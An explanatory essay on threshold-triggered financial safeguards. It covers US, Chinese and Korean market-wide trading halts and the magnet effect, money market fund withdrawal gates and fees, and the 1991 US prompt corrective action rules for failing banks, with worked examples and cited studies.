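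Exchanges had also been rehearsing the 13 percent halt and the 20 percent closure, which have never been triggered. In 2019, while preparing a test of how to open the market on the morning after a closure, the exchanges discovered that they had different plans. They also found that if the market had shut early, one of the central data systems would have rejected the closing prices that primary exchanges send out after 4:00 p.m. Although the rule had been agreed on for years, only the rehearsal revealed these problems, which the exchanges corrected in March 2020.

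After the halts, the exchanges proposed that important trading firms take part in at least one test a year. The SEC objected that this did not oblige the exchanges to join the tests themselves or to keep checking whether the rule still made sense. Under the version it approved in March 2022, the exchanges must join every industry-wide test and report to the SEC within six months of any halt. A 5 percent fall in the market also automatically requires them to review the rule. The SEC had recognized in 1997 that the thresholds needed to be re-examined at least once a year, but the point thresholds were out of date again by October of that year.

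News reports up to late November 2026 record no American market-wide halt after March 18, 2020. The index lost nearly 6 percent on April 4, 2025 (finanzen.at), passing the 5 percent mark for a review but not triggering a halt. On November 20, 2026, it fell 3.7 percent, its seventh loss in a row, according to NDTV Profit's *Nasdaq 100 Has Worst Week Since 2020 On AI Drama*. Each day's thresholds are measured from the previous day's close, so a market can lose a lot over a week or two without triggering a halt.

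The following Monday, futures trading did pause, but because prices had risen. CoinGape's *Nasdaq Halts Futures Trading After 7% Surge, Stocks Surge at Market Open* (2026) reports that Nasdaq-100 futures jumped to CME's 7 percent upper limit about ten minutes before the stock market opened. Stocks opened normally because the market-wide rule applies only to falls.

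## Trading halts that fired repeatedly in China in 2016 and Korea in 2026

The American rule has stopped the whole market on only five days since 1988. China's version closed the market on two of its first four trading days, and the regulator then dropped it. Korea has kept its rule, which has wider thresholds, but the exchange had to use it repeatedly in 2026. Both cases bear on why American advisers suggested a higher threshold in 2016. They worried that traders who see a halt coming may sell faster and trigger it.

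### Two sessions in January 2016

The CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, lost 45 percent between June and August 2015. According to Jian, Zhu and colleagues in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) asked for comments on a market-wide trading halt that September, announced the rule on December 4, and brought it into force on January 1, 2016. If the CSI 300 rose or fell 5 percent from the previous day's close, trading in shares and index futures stopped for 15 minutes. If it moved 7 percent, trading stopped for the day. The 15-minute halt applied only before 2:45 p.m., a quarter of an hour before the close, according to China Daily (2016).

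On the first trading day, Monday, January 4, the index spent most of the morning about 4 percent down and reached the first threshold soon after the lunch break. Three days later it reached that threshold within 15 minutes of the opening. Published times differ by about a minute; the times here follow Jian and colleagues.

| | Monday, January 4 | Thursday, January 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Index down 5%, trading stops | 1:12 p.m. | 9:42 a.m. |
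| Trading resumes | 1:27 p.m. | 9:57 a.m. |
| Index down 7%, market closes | 1:33 p.m. | 9:58 a.m. |
| Trading time lost to the closure | about 1 hour 27 minutes | about 3 hours 32 minutes |

In the last six minutes of trading on Monday, CSI 300 shares worth about 16.5 billion yuan changed hands, according to a report by the bank UBS that the financial news site 鉅亨網 (2016) summarized. That was 11 percent of the day's turnover in about 4 percent of the session, which lasted some 139 minutes, so shares were trading at roughly two and a half times the day's average pace. Some of this must have been orders that traders had prepared during the halt. UBS thought that fear of being unable to sell had also made people rush to sell.

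Before the market opened on Tuesday, CSRC spokesman Deng Ge defended the rule in a statement that 科技日报 printed in full in *证监会发声明回应大股东减持、熔断机制* (2016). He said that Monday's halt had to some extent given investors time to cool off, and that the market needed time to get used to a new system. He promised to adjust the rule based on experience.

On Thursday the index opened down 1.66 percent, its highest point of the day. A newspaper report by 唐 (2016) gives the Shanghai exchange's account of what happened at each threshold. The index combines prices from two exchanges, which needed time to calculate it, pass it on and stop their own systems. By the time trading stopped at 9:43:02, the index was down 5.38 percent, almost a fifth of the way from the first threshold to the second. After the restart, the last trade came at 9:59:09, with the index down 7.21 percent. In about 15 minutes of trading,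 more than 1,600 shares had fallen by 10 percent, the most that Chinese rules allowed an individual share to lose in a day.

The CSRC suspended the rule that evening. In a statement quoted in Shine's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker*, it denied that the halts were the main reason for the slump but accepted that they had done more harm than good. It said a "magnet effect" had led investors to sell as the index approached a threshold.

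The next day, with no rule in force, the CSI 300 dipped in the morning and then gained 2.04 percent (Jackson, 2016, *China reverses course on circuit-breaker mechanism, highlighting continued financial policy uncertainty*). The gain is hard to credit to the suspension alone, because the CSRC had also eased a second fear on Thursday by announcing new limits on sales by large shareholders. A six-month ban on those sales was due to expire that Friday, and investors had worried all week about what would follow. *A股再度熔断 “心结”待解价值渐显* (李, 2016) also attributes Thursday's fall to a weaker yuan, overnight losses in Europe and America, and oil below $35 a barrel.

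### Two points from closure

Analysts and investors complained that the thresholds were too low and too close together, according to *China suspends market circuit breaker mechanism after stock market rout*. New York's two thresholds in October 1997 were almost as close together. In both markets, traders knew after the first halt that a further fall of two or three percentage points would leave them unable to sell until the next day.

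On January 4, the second threshold was 2 points away with 93 minutes of trading left. If the index had moved at random, it would have had roughly a 25 percent chance of touching that threshold before the close. This estimate assumes the index was as volatile as CSI 300 futures on the days when the rule was in force. Their price had a standard deviation of about 0.18 percent a minute, according to Jian and colleagues' figures, which leave out everything after each first halt. At that rate, a typical movement over 93 minutes would be 0.18 × √93, or about 1.7 points. With a gap of 6 points, as between the first two American thresholds, the chance would have been below 0.1 percent.

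Suppose an investor needs to sell that day, perhaps to repay a loan. Being locked in overnight would cost her 3 percent of her holding, while selling at once in a nervous market would cost 0.5 percent. She should sell at once if she thinks the chance of closure is above one in six, so she sells at 25 percent and waits at 0.1 percent. Her sale pushes the index a little closer to the level that triggers closure, which raises the chance of closure for the next investor, who may have been content to wait until then.

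By the same calculation, there is almost no chance that random movement would carry the index 2 points in six minutes, let alone the 1.6 points it lost in two minutes on January 7, so ordinary volatility does not explain these moves. Traders rushing to sell before the market closed would explain them, but sell orders that had built up during the halt would also explain at least part of them.

### Why prices fall faster near a halt

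Economists suspected something like this soon after the United States adopted its rule in 1988. Sifat and Mohamad (2020), in *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets*, treat a 1994 model by Avanidhar Subrahmanyam as the pioneering one. In the model, people who have to trade normally spread their orders over time. When a halt looks likely, they all bring their orders forward, and the price moves towards the threshold.

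*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) gets the same result without assuming that anyone is forced to trade or lacks information. An earlier draft (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) models a market that closes for the rest of the day after a 5 percent fall, a rule similar to China's.

The model has two groups of investors, one stock, and one day of trading. The optimists have higher expectations for the stock than the pessimists, so they borrow from the pessimists to buy more of it than they could with their own money. While the market is open, the price is an average of what the two groups think the stock is worth, weighted by each group's wealth.

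A closure changes this because nobody can trade until the end of the day. An optimist in debt could lose everything if bad news arrived in the meantime, because he couldn't sell as the price fell. So by the time the market closes, the optimists have paid off all their debt and hold only the stock they can buy with their own money. The pessimists, however few they are, must buy the rest, so the closing price has to drop to what they think the stock is worth.

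Suppose optimists value the stock at 100 and pessimists value it at 98.5. If the pessimists own a tenth of the wealth, the open-market price is about 99.85, and a halt lowers it to 98.5, a loss of 1.35. If they own half the wealth, the open-market price is 99.25, and a halt lowers it by only 0.75. A halt therefore lowers the price more when pessimists own less of the wealth, because the open-market price is further above their valuation.

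The optimists start to sell before the halt because they can see the price approaching the threshold. Bad news then lowers the price both because the stock is worth less and because a closure has become more likely, and this extra sensitivity raises volatility. In the 2017 draft, the stock's underlying value has a daily volatility of 3 percent. A quarter of the way through the day, volatility at the threshold reaches 6 percent, compared with just over 3 percent in a market with no halt. Three-quarters of the way through, it reaches only 4.5 percent, because a later closure traps investors for less time.

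Chen and colleagues define the magnet effect by comparing the probability that the price falls to the threshold within, say, 30 minutes when there is a halt rule with the probability that it falls to the same level when there isn't. The two are nearly equal when the price is far from the threshold. As the price drops, the probability with a halt rule becomes higher than the probability without one, and they are equal again only at the threshold, where both are 100 percent.

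Past prices understate how often the market will fall by 5 percent once the rule exists, because they come from a time without it. A designer who uses the natural method of counting past falls will therefore choose a threshold that is too tight, and the error is largest for tight thresholds. False-alarm rates estimated beforehand have the same flaw wherever people can react to the trigger.

In the model, the halt makes daily price swings of more than 6.5 percent rarer, but swings of between 4.5 and 6.5 percent more common. A regulator who cares mostly about the worst days might accept that trade-off.

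Whether a halt leaves investors better off depends on why they were trading. Some trade to share risk, as when a person who can't afford a large loss sells to someone who can, and a halt prevents this. Others trade because they are mistaken about what the stock is worth, and they lose money on average, so a halt protects them. Chen and colleagues find that a halt can lower overall welfare if risk sharing is the more important motive, and raise it if mistaken beliefs are. The protection was slight in the draft's example, where the better-informed investors began the day with 90 percent of the wealth and ended it with an average of 90.43 percent without a halt and 90.36 percent with one.

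Two assumptions limit how far the model applies. First, the closure lasts until the end of the day, as it did at China's second threshold. A 15-minute halt gives an optimist much less reason to pay off his debts. Second, investors have to guard against losing everything. In another version in the draft, the stock's fall during the closure is limited, so optimists can keep some debt. In that version, the halt still raises volatility if optimists own 30 or 60 percent of the wealth, but if they own 90 percent, as in the main example, it lowers volatility and raises the price.

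### What the tests found

Market-wide halts are rare, so most researchers have looked for the magnet effect in price limits on single stocks. Sifat and Mohamad found that the results of these studies were mixed. Many early studies also used daily prices, which don't show a rush that lasts only a few minutes.

At least four studies have tested market-wide halts more directly. Chen and colleagues did so in the empirical half of their 2024 article, which Vereckey describes in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. Jian and colleagues studied halts in China, and the World Federation of Exchanges, the trade body for exchange operators, studied the American halts of March 2020. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined nine halts from the same month in six countries and also simulated a market of artificial traders.

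| Study | Data | What happened near the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Vereckey, on Chen and colleagues' tests | S&P 500 futures, 2013–2020 | Volatility and trading volume rose, and returns became more skewed towards losses |
| Jian and colleagues | Chinese index futures, December 2015 and January 2016 | Sudden price jumps became likelier; ordinary volatility and the chance of a further fall did not change |
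| World Federation of Exchanges | American shares, March 2020 | Traders held back from aggressive trading |
| Dong and colleagues | Nine halts in six countries, March 2020 | Prices moved faster, but in most cases volume fell |

Chen and colleagues have the most data because they measured the market's distance from its nearest threshold at every moment over several years, not just when trading halted. Volatility rose more steeply as the market got closer to the threshold, as their model predicts. But markets usually become more volatile when they fall a long way, so some of this pattern would probably appear even without a halt rule.

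Jian and colleagues compared days with the rule to days without it. In the last ten trading days of 2015, they found 13 jumps in the main futures contract in 2,700 minutes, or about 0.5 percent of minutes. In the four days the rule was in force, counting only up to the first halt on days that had one, they found 10 jumps in 624 minutes, or 1.6 percent, and the average jump was more than twice as large. Jumps became more likely as the index neared the threshold. In another period, when the index fell just as far but no rule existed, distance from the same level made no clear difference. This is the best evidence that the rule itself mattered, but it rests on ten jumps and two approaches to a threshold. The researchers also assume that no major economic news arrived in those four days, which is hard to reconcile with newspaper reports about the yuan and oil.

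The exchanges' trade body reached the opposite conclusion, and its chief executive took the results as proof that the American halts "are designed adequately". Its members run such halts, so they have an interest in the answer. More importantly, March 2020 offered little chance to see a magnet effect. Three of the four halts came so soon after the opening that traders had hardly any time to watch prices approach the threshold, and traders faced 15 minutes without trading rather than the loss of a whole session.

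Dong and colleagues' results don't clearly support either side. Prices accelerated, as a magnet effect requires, but volume fell in most of the nine cases, whereas a rush to sell should raise it. Perhaps buyers withdrew and the few remaining sales moved the price further. In China, by contrast, demand for quick trades rose while the supply of standing offers stayed about the same. The simulated market reproduces the patterns of March 2020, so the proposed mechanism could have caused them, but the match doesn't show that it did.

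I think this evidence favors a magnet effect that depends on how the halt is designed, though it doesn't establish a general law. The effect appears to be large when the market is close to a long closure and small when it faces only a short pause.

Chen advises setting thresholds in proportion to a market's normal volatility, which would have given China a wider band than the United States. He also doubts that price alone is a good indicator, and would have regulators look for direct signs of disorder. That would leave officials a good deal of discretion, whereas anyone can check whether an index has fallen 7 percent. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes a halt that starts at a set level of volatility instead of a set price, which softens the magnet effect in its model. Liu and Zeng (2018), in *Circuit Breakers and Contagion*, prefer separate halts for each stock, because under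 a market-wide rule a crash in one share can drag down others that had no bad news.

### Korea's wider thresholds

Korea's circuit breaker has three stages, triggered by falls of 8, 15 and 20 percent, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). The first two each stop trading for 20 minutes, after which a 10-minute auction sets a single price, and the third closes the market for the day. The main index, the KOSPI, and the index of smaller companies, the KOSDAQ, have separate triggers. On July 28, 2026, the first stage began only after the KOSPI had been down more than 8 percent for over a minute, a delay meant to keep a momentary dip from halting trading.

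The KOSPI opened 5.26 percent down that day as investors sold technology shares, and by 10:16 a.m. it had lost 8.04 percent. After the halt it kept falling and closed 10.84 percent down, still about four points short of the next threshold. If the gap between thresholds had been only two points, as in China, a fall of 10 percent would have closed the market.

On July 29 the KOSPI fell more than 8 percent again, and trading stopped at 12:31 p.m. The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) calls this the exchange's eighth circuit breaker of the year. That count may include halts on the KOSDAQ, which the exchange also runs, in which case the KOSPI had fewer than eight. Reports of the previous day's halt also differ. Xinhua reported a halt on the KOSPI when the KOSDAQ was down 6.54 percent, while Korea JoongAng Daily's *Policy failure is behind roller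 coaster market* describes a halt across both markets, so one tally could count July 28 as one halt and another as two.

Korea also has a milder trigger, the sidecar, which suspends program trading (orders that computers send in batches) for five minutes when the futures market moves sharply. The KOSPI had 42 sidecars by July 28, about one every three or four trading days, compared with 26 in all of 2008, during the global financial crisis. Between July 10 and July 24, at least one of the two markets had a sidecar in ten consecutive sessions. When sidecars are this frequent, traders can learn little from them about whether a day is unusual.

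Korea JoongAng Daily argues that sidecars may make matters worse, because orders pile up during the five minutes and then flood the market. The newspaper offers no measurements, and testing the claim would require a comparison with similar falls that set off no sidecar. But the worry is reasonable, because a sidecar holds back only some orders while other trading continues, whereas a full halt ends with an auction that clears the waiting orders. The United States dropped its own sidecar in 1999 after finding that it did little to slow falls, and the newspaper argues that Korea should reconsider its sidecar too.

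It puts more of the blame on funds that multiply the daily gains and losses of a single share. Suppose such a fund has $100 of investors' money and promises double the share's daily return, so it holds $200 of the share. If the share falls 10 percent, the fund loses $20, leaving investors with $80 and the holding worth $180. The fund then has to sell $20 of the share in a falling market to bring the holding back to double investors' money. Portfolio insurers did much the same in 1987. A halt can delay these sales but doesn't remove the need for them.

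Korean regulators acted on the funds first. They brought tougher requirements for buyers, including higher minimum deposits, forward to July 31. The chairman of the Financial Services Commission, Lee Eog-weon, said limits on how much each person could invest were under review.

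## Withdrawal limits on money market funds

From 2016 to 2023, American rules let some money market funds stop investors from withdrawing their cash. A money market fund pools investors' money and lends it for short periods, for example by buying Treasury bills or commercial paper (short-term debt that companies issue). Because investors can withdraw on demand, many companies use these funds to hold cash they will need soon. According to the SEC's *Money Market Fund Reforms* (2023), American money market funds held over $5.7 trillion in March 2023. Government funds, which lend almost entirely to the government or against its debt, held $4.4 trillion of this, and prime funds, which lend mostly to companies and banks, held $1 trillion.

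Prime funds are prone to runs because they promise cash on demand but own debt that is hard to sell quickly. The fund uses its cash to pay investors who leave early the current price. If many others follow, it has to sell its commercial paper, perhaps at a loss that falls on the investors who stayed, so everyone has a reason to leave before the others. In September 2008, one prime fund lost money on the debt of the failed bank Lehman Brothers and could no longer pay the usual $1 a share. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions*, estimate that investors then took roughly two weeks to withdraw about 30 percent of the money in institutional prime funds, which serve companies and pension plans.

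### The 30 percent line

In 2010 the SEC required every prime fund to keep at least 30 percent of its assets in "weekly liquid assets", meaning cash, Treasury debt and other holdings that turn into cash within a week. In 2014 it adopted a rule, effective October 2016, that made the same 30 percent a trigger. If a fund fell below that level, its board could charge a fee of up to 2 percent on withdrawals, or suspend withdrawals (known in the industry as a gate) for up to 10 business days in any 90-day period. Below 10 percent, a 1 percent fee applied unless the board decided against it. Each fund also had to publish its weekly liquid assets on its website every day.

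Crossing the 30 percent line allowed a fund's board to impose a fee or gate if it thought that was in the fund's best interests, but nothing happened automatically. The SEC hoped gates would give panicking investors time to cool off, and fees would make those who left pay for the cash they drained. But commissioner Kara Stein warned that investors would rush to leave as a gate became more likely. She also expected a run on one fund to spread, because investors in other funds would fear gates there too. Two of the five commissioners voted against the rule.

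### Leaving at 32 percent

Suppose a fund has $10 billion, of which $3.2 billion, or 32 percent, is in weekly liquid assets. If it pays out R billion from those assets, the ratio becomes (3.2 − R)/(10 − R). The ratio falls to 30 percent when R is about 0.29, which is less than 3 percent of the fund. In the crisis weeks of March 2020, institutional prime funds lost about 3 percent of their assets a day. A fund that started at 45 percent could lose 21 percent of its money before falling to 30 percent, which would take more than a week at that pace.

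Suppose a company treasurer has $50 million in the fund and needs it for wages in two weeks. If she moves it to a government fund that pays half a percentage point less interest a year, she gives up about $10,000. If she stays and the board charges a 2 percent fee, she loses $1 million. She should leave if she thinks the chance of a fee is above 1 percent, and a gate could be worse than a fee if she can't borrow to pay the wages. The published ratio is a day or two old, so a fund listed at 32 percent may already be at 30. Her withdrawal lowers the ratio to about 31.7 percent for everyone else, much as sales near a trading halt can bring the halt closer.

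Making the withdrawal penalty optional does little to keep an investor in the fund, because even a small chance of the penalty is enough to make her leave.

The rule also gave fund managers a bad incentive. If the fund meets $300 million of withdrawals from its liquid assets, the ratio falls to 29.9 percent. If it sells commercial paper instead, the ratio rises to 33 percent. A manager who wants to reassure investors will therefore sell paper into a market with few buyers and keep the cash meant for withdrawals. In March 2020, publicly offered institutional prime funds sold longer-term debt worth 15 percent of their assets, compared with a monthly average of 4 percent before the pandemic. *Investor size, liquidity and prime money market fund stress*, an article from the Bank for International Settlements, also found that managers mostly sold less liquid assets, which may have made cash scarcer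 across the market.

### Did the threshold make the run worse?

Institutional prime funds lost $96 billion, about 30 percent of their assets, in the two weeks from March 9, 2020. Li and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, used daily data from February 6 to March 20 to test whether the 30 percent threshold for weekly liquid assets contributed to these outflows. They compared each fund's daily flows with the latest weekly liquid assets figure visible to investors, controlling for fund size, age, yield, expenses and risky holdings.

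Before March 9, a fund's weekly liquid assets made no clear difference to its flows. After that date, a fund with 10 percentage points less in weekly liquid assets lost about 1.4 percentage points more of its money each day. Li and colleagues split the funds by weekly liquid assets into those below 40 percent, between 40 and 50 percent, and above 50 percent. In the lowest group, having 6.5 percentage points less in weekly liquid assets was associated with extra outflows of about 2 percent a day, a third more than in the highest group. Outflows therefore sped up moderately near the line, but liquidity also mattered to investors in funds well above it.

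A fund close to 30 percent is also short of cash, which could frighten investors even without a gate. Two comparisons help separate this effect from that of the gate. First, funds also had to publish their *daily* liquid assets, the share they could turn into cash within a day, but no gate depended on this figure. Investors worried about cash should have cared about it at least as much as weekly liquid assets, yet it had no clear effect on outflows. Second, in the 2008 run, when there were no gates, funds with 10 points less in weekly liquid assets had daily outflows only about 0.2 points higher, and outflows did not speed up as funds neared 30 percent.

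The comparison with 2008 has two weaknesses. No official measure of weekly liquid assets existed then, so the researchers had to estimate one from weekly data. Investors in 2020 could also look up the figure every day, which might explain part of the difference. The result for daily liquid assets suggests that publication alone doesn't cause a run, but publication may have strengthened the fear of gates by letting all investors watch the same number.

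Causation might also run the other way, since withdrawals reduce liquid assets. Li and colleagues addressed this by using the amount of debt each fund held that was due to mature during the crisis, which was fixed before the run began. Each dollar of maturing debt raised weekly liquid assets by about 60 cents, and funds whose ratios were higher for this reason had smaller outflows. This is good evidence that the ratio affected withdrawals, but it doesn't show that investors feared gates in particular, because maturing debt also leaves a fund with more cash. The case against the threshold therefore rests mainly on the two comparisons.

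The threshold also can't explain the whole run. Retail prime funds, which serve individuals, lost about 11 percent of their assets in the last three weeks of March. Cipriani and La Spada (2021), in *Sophisticated and Unsophisticated Runs*, found that retail investors left funds whose management companies had seen large withdrawals by institutions, and did not respond to weekly liquid assets. The pandemic had made all kinds of investors want cash and government debt, and the 30 percent line probably made an existing run worse.

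### What the boards and the Federal Reserve did

No board charged a fee or suspended withdrawals. Only one fund, Northern Institutional Prime Obligations Portfolio, fell below the threshold during the crisis, reaching a low of 27 percent. Investors continued to leave, and in July the fund decided to close.

Boards had good reasons not to impose fees or gates. The SEC notes that a board may delay charging a fee because it fears damage to its reputation, especially if similar funds are not charging one. The fund manager Invesco told the SEC that any fund that needed a gate would probably have to close permanently. Under the 2014 rule, investors could see when a fund was nearing the public threshold, as with an automatic trigger, but its board could still delay acting, as with discretion. The possibility of a fee or gate gave investors a reason to run, and because no board imposed either, neither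 slowed withdrawals.

The Federal Reserve stopped the run with a facility, announced on March 18, that lent to banks so they could buy assets from money market funds. A bank pledged the assets as collateral and did not have to repay the loan from its own money if they lost value, so in effect the funds were selling to the Federal Reserve. Investors withdrew another 11 percent of institutional prime funds' assets before the facility opened on March 23. Funds then sold about $53 billion of assets through it in seven business days. Anadu, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) put total sales at about $58 billion.

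Daily flows at institutional prime funds improved by about 1.5 percentage points over the following two weeks, and by more at funds with few liquid assets. The Federal Reserve was also supporting other markets, so Li and colleagues compared these funds with offshore dollar funds that held the same kinds of assets but could not use the facility. The offshore funds had lost about 25 percent of their assets and recovered more slowly, which suggests that the facility itself helped.

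The SEC designed its post-2008 reforms so that prime funds could survive a crisis without emergency help. But the Federal Reserve then rescued them for the second time in 12 years, and investors have reason to expect a third rescue.

### The 2023 reform

In 2023 the SEC abolished temporary gates and stopped tying fees to weekly liquid assets. It also raised the minimum for those assets from 30 to 50 percent. Institutional prime funds, and similar funds that lend to states and cities, must now charge a fee on any day when withdrawals exceed new deposits by more than 5 percent of the fund.

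| | 2014 rule, upper threshold | 2014 rule, lower threshold | 2023 mandatory fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Weekly liquid assets | Weekly liquid assets | The day's net withdrawals |
| Threshold | Below 30% of assets | Below 10% of assets | Above 5% of net assets |
| Action | Fee of up to 2%, or a gate | Fee of 1% | Fee equal to the estimated cost of selling assets |
| Board's role | Chooses whether to act | Can cancel or change the fee | Must charge it unless the cost is below 0.01% |

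The fund sets the fee by estimating what it would lose if it sold the same percentage of each of its holdings to meet the withdrawals. If that loss is 0.3 percent, an investor who takes out $1 million that day pays $3,000. The fee has no upper limit, and a fund that cannot make an estimate charges 1 percent. At other times, the board of any prime fund must charge a fee of up to 2 percent if it decides that a fee is in the fund's best interests.

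The SEC changed the indicator mainly because investors could predict the old one. A fund with 32 percent in weekly liquid assets on Monday is likely to be near 30 on Tuesday. Tuesday's withdrawals are harder to predict from Monday's because they depend on what many other investors decide that day. An investor who joins a rush also raises her own chance of paying the fee. This weakens the incentive to run but doesn't remove it, since an investor who expects heavy withdrawals tomorrow can still leave today.

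The new threshold may also be too high to matter much in a crisis like that of March 2020. In the worst week of that month, publicly offered institutional prime funds lost about 20 percent of their assets, or about 4 percent a day. At that rate, a fund would not have had to charge the fee, though its board can set a lower threshold.

Most of the industry welcomed the end of the 30 percent link. J.P. Morgan's asset managers told the SEC that institutional clients had treated 30 percent as a "bright line". Some firms wanted to keep gates and let boards use them at any time, but the SEC replied that the possibility of a gate would still frighten investors.

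Fees were more controversial. Several firms argued that funds usually meet withdrawals with money from debt that is about to mature, so investors who leave impose no cost on those who stay. The SEC answered that the fund must later rebuild its liquid assets, at the expense of the remaining investors. It admitted that it had no fund-by-fund data on these losses, but pointed to the heavy sales and poor prices of March 2020.

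Managers of institutional funds that take money only from related funds asked for an exemption. Those funds had lost only about 6 percent of their assets between March 9 and 20, but the SEC refused, saying their investors might also need cash in a crisis.

The law firm K&L Gates complained in *Out With the Old in With the New* (2023) that the SEC adopted mandatory fees without giving the industry enough chance to comment on them. The SEC had originally proposed *swing pricing*, which lowers the share price for everyone who buys or sells on a day of net withdrawals. Firms had said that this would be hard to operate and could delay payments, and many had told the SEC that they would prefer fees.

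Only one suspension tied to weekly liquid assets remains, and it is optional. A board that has decided to close its fund may permanently stop withdrawals if those assets fall below 10 percent of the total. Investors could in principle rush to withdraw before a fund reaches this threshold too, but it is much further away. A fund that started at the new 50 percent minimum and paid every withdrawal from its liquid assets would reach it only after investors had withdrawn about 44 percent of the fund's money.

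## Mandatory closure of failing banks under the 1991 US law

In the 1980s, American supervisors of savings and loan associations, or thrifts, were free to do nothing when a thrift got into trouble, much as the boards of money market funds were when their funds neared their threshold in 2020. Thrifts were supposed to hold capital worth about 5 percent of their assets, but supervisors let hundreds stay open after their capital had run out. Choosing not to act against a weak bank in the hope that it recovers is called forbearance. In 1991 Congress passed a law that sets out what supervisors must do as a bank's capital falls, and generally requires them to close the bank before the capital is gone.

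### What waiting cost

Thrifts took short-term deposits and made long-term, fixed-rate mortgages. Suppose a thrift had $100 million of mortgages paying 7 percent and had to pay 10 percent to keep its depositors. It would lose $3 million a year, so capital of $5 million would last less than two years. The interest rate on three-month Treasury bills peaked at 16.3 percent in May 1981 (Thomson 1993, *The Cost of Buying Time*).

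Supervisors responded by lowering the capital requirement to 4 percent in 1980 and 3 percent in 1982. They also let thrifts report more capital than ordinary accounting rules allowed. Even under ordinary rules, the number of insolvent thrifts depended on how capital was defined. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, counted 222 in December 1982. *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Tab* (Kane and Yu, 1994) gives the number as 415 when intangible assets such as goodwill are excluded.

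Supervisors hoped that interest rates would fall, and after 1982 they did. But supervisors also lacked the money to close large numbers of thrifts, because closing one meant paying its insured depositors and the thrifts' insurance fund was too small. Neither the president nor Congress was willing to refill the fund in the early 1980s, so a strict closure rule would have achieved little without more money.

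Insolvent thrifts had a reason to gamble. Suppose a thrift with no capital left can make an investment that is equally likely to gain $3 million or lose $5 million. On average the investment loses $1 million, but the owners keep any gain and the insurer bears any loss. Thrifts' assets grew by almost 20 percent a year in 1983 and 1984, and the thrifts that later failed more than doubled in size between 1982 and 1985. By 1987, bad loans and investments, particularly in real estate in the Southwest, accounted for nearly all of the industry's remaining problems. Insolvent thrifts also offered high rates to attract deposits, which raised costs for healthy ones. In Texas, solvent thrifts had to pay half a percentage point more on deposits than thrifts elsewhere.

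The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that waiting to close or sell insolvent thrifts cost $66 billion in 1990 dollars. American Banker's *Eased Regulations Doubled Cost Of the Thrift Bailout, Study Says* reports that a House committee chairman requested the estimate when regulators were considering another round of leniency. CBO examined 1,130 thrifts that supervisors had closed or sold, or soon would. They had been insolvent for an average of 38 months, and dealing with them cost $127 billion. CBO estimated that acting as soon as each became insolvent would have cost $61 billion.

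Kane and Yu object that the estimate leaves out thrifts that recovered because supervisors gave them time. *Budget Office took pains in estimating bailout*, a letter in American Banker defending the estimate, addresses this point. About 345 thrifts had been insolvent at some time in the 1980s but were solvent in 1991. CBO expected 70 percent of them to fail eventually, and allowing for the others lowered the estimated cost of delay by only $1.5 billion. The $61 billion figure is less certain because it comes from a model of closures that never happened.

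Ramon DeGennaro and Thomson avoided the selection problem by following 952 thrifts that were already below the capital standard at the end of 1979. By July 1992 supervisors had closed 362 of them, at more than twice the estimated cost of dealing with all 952 in 1980. By contrast, George Benston and Mike Carhill argued from data for 1985 to 1989 that forbearance had paid off for taxpayers, mainly because many troubled thrifts did not take excessive risks. Kane and Yu used the same data but estimated the market value of each thrift's assets and debts, and found that the cost of delay rose on average, though not every year. A supervisor who waited could therefore be lucky for a year or two, even though waiting was a bad policy overall.

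### From well capitalized to closed

The 1991 law calls its system *prompt corrective action*. According to the U.S. Code section of that name, its purpose is to deal with troubled banks at "the least possible long-term loss" to the deposit insurance fund. Supervisors place each bank in one of five categories based on its leverage ratio (core capital divided by total assets) and two risk-based ratios, which give risky assets more weight than safe ones. A bank that misses any one of the minimums falls into a lower category.

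GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) gives the thresholds that applied during the financial crisis. The table leaves out one of the two risk-based ratios.

| Category | Leverage ratio | Total risk-based ratio | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 5% or more | 10% or more | No restrictions |
| Adequately capitalized | 4% or more | 8% or more | Limits on deposits obtained through brokers |
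| Undercapitalized | Below 4% | Below 8% | The bank must produce a plan to restore its capital |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 3% | Below 6% | Stronger measures, such as replacing managers |
| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less | Not used | Closure, generally within 90 days |

Closure means handing the bank to a receiver, normally the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which sells the assets and pays the creditors. The bank's main regulator and the FDIC can delay closure only if they both agree and document why another course would cost the insurance fund less. Supervisors can downgrade a bank for unsafe practices, but only low tangible equity (roughly, core capital minus intangible assets) can put it in the bottom category.

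Suppose a bank has $1 billion of assets and $60 million of capital, all of it tangible, and its borrowers start to default. Assume its risk-based ratios never put it in a lower category than its leverage ratio does.

| Total losses recorded | Capital left | Assets left | Ratio | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $60 million | $1,000 million | 6.0% | Well capitalized |
| $15 million | $45 million | $985 million | 4.6% | Adequately capitalized |
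| $25 million | $35 million | $975 million | 3.6% | Undercapitalized |
| $35 million | $25 million | $965 million | 2.6% | Significantly undercapitalized |
| $43 million | $17 million | $957 million | 1.8% | Critically undercapitalized |

The bank falls from the top category to closure after losing 4.3 percent of its original assets. If its accounts are right, its assets are still worth $17 million more than its debts, so closing it should cost the insurance fund little or nothing.

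### The law in the financial crisis

The law had its first serious test after 2007. Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into one of the three lowest categories. GAO found that 270 of them failed and that each failure cost the insurance fund money. Another 46 disappeared, many through mergers, with little or no loss to the fund. Of the rest, 223 were still in trouble at the end of the period, and only 30 had recovered.

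The median loss was 27.7 percent of the failed bank's assets. For the bank in the example, that would be about $265 million, even though its accounts still showed $17 million of capital. Some of this loss came from closing the banks and selling their assets in a bad market, but the loss is far too large for reported capital to have been a good guide to what the banks were worth.

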